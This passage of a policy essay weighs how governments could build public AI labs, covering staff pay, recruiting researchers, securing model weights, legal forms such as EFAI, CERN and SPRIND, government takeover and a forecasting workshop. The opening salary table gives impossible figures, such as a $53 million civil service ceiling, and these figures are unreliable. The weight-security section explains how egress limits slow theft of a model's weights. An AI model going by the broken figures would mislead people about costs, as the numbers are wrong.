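| US civil service ceiling | $53 million |
| Average base salary at Anthropic | $103 million |
| Average salary plus stock at OpenAI | $378 million |

European governments may give EFAI, their planned non-profit lab, 100 million GPU-hours a year, worth about $300 million. The lab's wage bill could be anywhere between a modest addition to this and the largest item in the budget. Staff costs matter less in bigger projects, making up about 14% of Juijn and colleagues' €31.5 billion budget and 13% of Leicht's $500 billion budget.

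Better engineers also waste less chip time. The Swiss team expects that nearly a third of the GPU-hours in a repeat of its main run would go to something other than training. If more experienced staff cut that share to a quarter, a lab with $300 million of computing time would save

$300 million × (1/3 − 1/4) = $25 million a year

That would cover half the extra cost of paying Anthropic's base salaries instead of the civil service maximum.

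The lab could also pay some staff more than others. If it paid 20 people like OpenAI staff and the other 180 at the civil service ceiling, the total would be about $85 million. The 180 might resent this, and a minister would have to defend it in public. According to jhallard, though, many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the mission and the problems they work on. They may accept less than the market rate, but they can also afford to leave if they come to dislike the lab's purpose.

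### Whether researchers could be "called home"

Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as either coming from or now working in a country other than the United States and China. They argue that a group of these countries could "call home" a large share of those researchers with good salaries, enough computing power and an inspiring project.

The word "or" widens the count, so the 87 include both an Italian who has spent 20 years at Google in California and an American professor in London. A government therefore cannot tell from the figure how many of these people already live within reach, or how many would move.

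Citations are also a poor measure of the ability to train large systems. They build up over decades and go to influential ideas, datasets and surveys. An engineer who keeps 10,000 chips working together may publish almost nothing, especially now that the leading labs are more secretive. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the memo, is one of the most-cited scientists alive. His research helped make modern AI possible, but he has not run a frontier training project.

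Meta is an awkward example for the memo's argument. Abecassis and colleagues say it has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. Yet until late 2025 it employed Yann LeCun, one of the field's most cited researchers. LeCun was mostly pursuing alternatives to language models, so Meta's struggles don't reflect on his ability, but they do suggest that hiring highly cited researchers doesn't ensure success with language models. Meta then hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars. In early 2026, jhallard judged that it had still not caught up with the top American labs, which suggests that even the right people need time to become a team.

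Researchers can also work for American companies without leaving home. In December 2024, OpenAI opened an office in Zurich with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind, and Meta hired all three about six months later. A public lab in Switzerland would have had to outbid both companies to hire these researchers, even though they already lived there.

Famous scientists could still help a public lab by choosing research directions and attracting younger colleagues. For the engineering, a government would learn more by reading the pre-training and infrastructure sections of the contributor lists, finding its own citizens, and asking what it would take to hire them. A lab of 200 might need only a couple of dozen such people if they were willing to teach the rest.

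### Protecting the weights

If the lab trained a dangerous model, it would have to keep anyone from stealing the weights. A thief could run the model without the lab's filters or monitoring, and could use further training to weaken the safeguards built into the weights. The lab couldn't cut off the thief's access as it could a customer's.

The file is large but not very hard to move. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 1.25 × 10¹³ bits, and

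copying time = size of the file ÷ speed of the connection

Copying a model's weights takes about three and a half hours at a billion bits a second. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to 10 million bits a second, copying takes two weeks, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing. Anthropic uses such a limit. The limit does not stop someone from carrying out a hard drive, and it slows honest researchers who need to move a model to another site. EFAI, which may use public machines in several countries, would have to protect the weights at each site.

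In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of protection. The highest is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They judged that no lab could yet reach it, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies. A public lab might get that help more easily than a company.

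Strict security would make hiring harder, since clearances take months and generally exclude foreigners. It would also slow the work, because engineers on a network cut off from the internet could not use commercial coding agents, which run on the companies' servers. The Centre for Future Generations, which published Juijn and colleagues' proposal, recommends strong protection against espionage in its *Frontier AI initiative*. It also recommends teams of mixed nationality, citing the more than 100 nationalities among researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A lab can do both to some degree, but each additional foreign nationality on a team adds a government that might pressure one of its members.

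A lab that publishes its model weights, as the lab behind Apertus does, avoids most of this trouble because nobody needs to steal them. A lab that exists to build expertise could therefore publish most of its models and keep a small secure site for the few that are too dangerous to release. Companies could also send confidential records or models to that site for inspection.

### Seven legal forms

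A lab's legal form affects whom it can hire, how soon it can start and whether anyone in government learns from it. The table gives judgements of seven legal forms on five criteria.

| Form | Freedom to set pay | Speed | Stable funding | Independence from companies | Passage of knowledge to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national laboratory run by a contractor | Fairly high | Fast if the laboratory exists | Weak, because Congress votes every year | Moderate | Good |
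| Treaty body like CERN | High | Very slow | Strong | Strong | Weak unless the treaty requires it |
| EU Joint Undertaking | Low | Moderate | Fairly strong | Moderate | Weak if outside teams do the training |
| European Future AI Initiative | Probably high | Moderate | Five years, partly in kind | Moderate | Not yet settled |
| SPRIND's competition | High | Fast | Two years | Weak once investors arrive | Weak |
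| "Airbus for AI" | High | Slow | Depends on sales and state support | Weak | Weak |
| State takeover of a company | Uncertain | Fast on paper | Very expensive | Strong | Good if the staff stay |

#### The contractor-run national laboratory

The US Department of Energy hires contractors to run 16 of its 17 national laboratories. Scientists at those laboratories work for the contractors, so the General Schedule and its pay ceiling don't apply to them. The government limits how much of any one person's pay it will reimburse, but the limit was $671,000 in 2025, more than three times the General Schedule ceiling. Laboratories that do mostly unclassified research also employ many foreign scientists.

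An existing laboratory could assemble a training team without a new law. Its director can usually spend up to about 6% of the budget on research the laboratory chooses itself. That is enough to start with small models, but a large training run would need money from Congress.

This form also gives staff the best route into government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a laboratory scientist work inside a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension, while still employed by the laboratory. An engineer could help CAISI test a new model and then go back to training models. The disadvantage is that the laboratory would depend on Congress's yearly budget, although a contractor with reserves can keep paying staff through a shutdown.

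#### CERN and the EU Joint Undertaking

CERN belongs to its member states, which founded it by treaty. It sets its own salaries, and the members pay in proportion to their national income, so no single government or company can easily close it. But CERN took eight years to get from a proposal to a working accelerator, which is longer than the time from GPT-2 to the present. Physicists proposed the laboratory in 1949, twelve states signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator began operating in 1957.

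CERN's convention also bars it from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Those rules suit particle physics, but an AI lab bound by them would have to publish any method it found for removing every safeguard from a popular model. A new treaty could allow exceptions, but the member states would then have to agree on who may see the unpublished results. CFG wants a European lab to move away from decisions by consensus, and disputes about secrecy would be a good reason to do so.

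Politicians use the comparison to CERN loosely. Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025) quotes European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen describing the planned gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI". The gigafactories will be data centres shared by many organisations, with no common research staff.

An EU Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU, member states and often industry, is quicker to set up than a body that needs a new treaty, because it needs only an EU regulation. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, is organising the AI gigafactories. Loupia (2026), in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*, reports that 18 member states are backing the call for bids EuroHPC opened in July, with €5 billion from Brussels. The call opened about 17 months after von der Leyen announced the plan.

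EuroHPC can act faster when it lends machines it already has. The Commission took about four months to choose the EUROPA consortium in its competition for a large open model. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*, the Italian company Domyn leads the consortium, and the model is to work in all 24 official EU languages. AI Central points out that choosing a single winner leaves no fallback if EUROPA fails. Officials face a further problem even if it succeeds, because the people who learn how to train the model will work for Domyn and its partners. EuroHPC could hire its own training engineers, but as a Joint Undertaking it pays staff on EU scales, which have already made it hard for the AI Office to recruit.

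#### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI, founded by France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland, tries to keep public computing power without putting researchers on public pay scales. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a way to pool public computing power and private investment.

According to Libnanews, EFAI will consist of a consortium of states and a non-profit European company, which will be the lab itself. The states are preparing the consortium as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets EU countries own and run digital projects together. The European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education* describes another EDIC, in which eight countries share digital services for education. EFAI's consortium will pool the computing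 time and be the company's shareholder. The company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

As a company, the lab should be able to pay far higher salaries than a ministry, but it is not clear how much cash it will have. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, in a mix of money, computing time and help from engineers. The founding partners, which include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, have not said how much of each they will provide. If a quarter is cash, the lab will have €40 million a year, enough for 80 people at the €500,000 average that Juijn and colleagues assume. That is about the size of the Swiss team, but the lab would have to pay all of them.

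AMD's role is less awkward than OpenAI's and Anthropic's roles in Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, because AMD doesn't sell frontier models. But AMD isn't neutral, because in October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of its shares if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips. The lab's engineers may also develop skills that apply mainly to AMD's hardware. The public computing time would give the lab some protection if a partner left.

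Even this form may be slow to set up. CFG described a non-profit "Frontier AI Initiative" that France, Germany and the Commission intended to launch in the first quarter of 2026. EFAI looks like its successor, and its founders expect to announce more contributors and begin operations in the second quarter of 2027. Before then, they have to set up both legal bodies, find a director and reserve the computing time. An advisory committee will help choose the director, the first research topics and the rules for sharing the machines. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network in Germany and, according to Super Express, Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS.

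The founders have said little about advising governments. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026), an AFP report, says the project is meant to help a new generation of European start-ups emerge. Since the seven governments will own the lab through the consortium, they could still require it to lend engineers to regulators and answer regulators' questions. This would be easiest now, while the statutes are unfinished and the lab has no staff who might object.

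#### SPRIND's competition and an "Airbus for AI"

Germany is paying several teams to start labs of their own. SPRIND, a federal agency founded in 2019 on the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency, is spending €125 million on this over two years. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* sets out the stages:

| Stage | Length | Teams | Most each team can receive |
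|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence that the idea works | 7 months | up to 10 | €3 million |
| Reliable engineering and signs that the method scales | 8 months | up to 6 | €8 million |
| A working prototype | 9 months | up to 3 | €15.5 million |

SPRIND's competition is a fast and fairly cheap way to try unusual ideas. It took applications until 1 June 2026 and planned for the first teams to start in July. Each team can set its own pay, and the state can stop funding the weaker ones after seven months. But the sums are small. Even the final €15.5 million would pay only about 40 people at €500,000 a year for nine months, with nothing left for chips. SPRIND hopes each winner will then raise about €1 billion, which would have to come from outside investors. Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives the end of June 2028 as the deadline for raising it. Calea Europeană's *Germania lansează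 o competiție de 125 milioane de euro* reports that Jano Costard, who runs the competition, calls the €125 million only a first step.

SPRIND's rules make sense for its goal of producing successful companies, but they do little for officials. They exclude teams that want to rebuild existing models, although rebuilding one is probably the best way for a newcomer to learn how the leading labs work. In the second stage, SPRIND asks teams to identify "technical secrets" that give them an advantage. Once the teams have investors, they will have every reason to keep those secrets from a regulator. In return for funding, SPRIND could, for example, ask each team to second one engineer to a testing institute for a year.

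Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle propose an "Airbus for AI", a frontier lab that would bring together governments and companies from several countries. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) summarises their policy brief. They point out that no European aircraft maker could compete with Boeing on its own in the 1960s, and that Airbus is now the largest aircraft maker in the world.

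Airbus shows that European governments can support a joint industrial project for decades. But it began as a partnership in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. An aircraft design can also sell for 30 years, which gives the partners time to recover their costs, while a leading AI model may be surpassed within months. And Airbus's aircraft engineers work for the company, so the countries that paid for its early aircraft still needed separate safety regulators with their own engineers.

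### Taking over a private lab

A government could also take control of a company that already has the chips, records and staff. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made this seem more plausible. Before declaring the company a supply chain risk, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it change its terms of service, according to jhallard. The Korean War-era act lets the government direct industrial production for national defence, but lawyers disagree about whether it could force a company to retrain a model. In the end, the government used its position as a customer to punish Anthropic and did not try to run the company.

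The main practical objection is that the government might acquire a lab's facilities but lose its staff. jhallard's essay imagines the Pentagon forcing Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The staff comply, but take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and others have to take over systems they don't fully understand. Nervous investors make it harder for the company to raise money. The government steps in with loans and asks for board seats and classified work, which divides the staff into those with clearances and those without. Employees' shares then lose value, people who joined for the money start to leave too, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

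This is openly a thought experiment, and each step depends on staff resisting and competitors being free to hire them. There is some evidence that staff would resist. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. Those employees had a standing job offer and were about to sell shares at a high price, so they risked less than someone leaving in protest at a government would. If the US government took over every leading American lab at once, staff would also have fewer places to go, and many would probably stay.

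A takeover would be a very expensive way to gain expertise, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Anthropic may soon be worth $900 billion, nearly twice what Leicht thinks a new frontier project would cost. If officials mainly want to understand the company's models, a legal right to see its records and question its engineers would teach them much of what they need for a tiny fraction of the price.

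*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy tried to estimate the odds of a government takeover and its alternatives. They considered the first AI system able to make leading teams' research on algorithms and model designs ten times faster, which they assumed would be built in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished version to use as it wished.

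On average, the participants put the chance of such a project building that system first at 34%:

| How the government would do it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Leading a consortium of labs | 14% |
| Hiring a single private contractor | 9% |
| Building it in a government lab | 4% |
| Nationalising a company partway through | 4% |
| Legally compelling a company | 3% |

The average 90% range for the total ran from 11% to 61%, and the policy experts gave a higher figure than the forecasters (40% versus 28%). Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. With 11 people and answers this uncertain, the difference between 4% for a government lab and 3% for legal compulsion means little. The preference for consortia and contractors is more believable, since those were also the most common forms among the government-led projects in a set of 35 past American innovations that the participants had studied.

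The forecast is about who will first build one very powerful system. A public lab that trained older models to teach officials would not count, however useful it was, so the 4% does not estimate the chance that the United States will set one up. Some of the reasoning still applies to such a lab. One consideration was that a government without its own experts might prefer to leave development to companies. If so, the expertise gap is itself an obstacle to building the lab that would narrow it.
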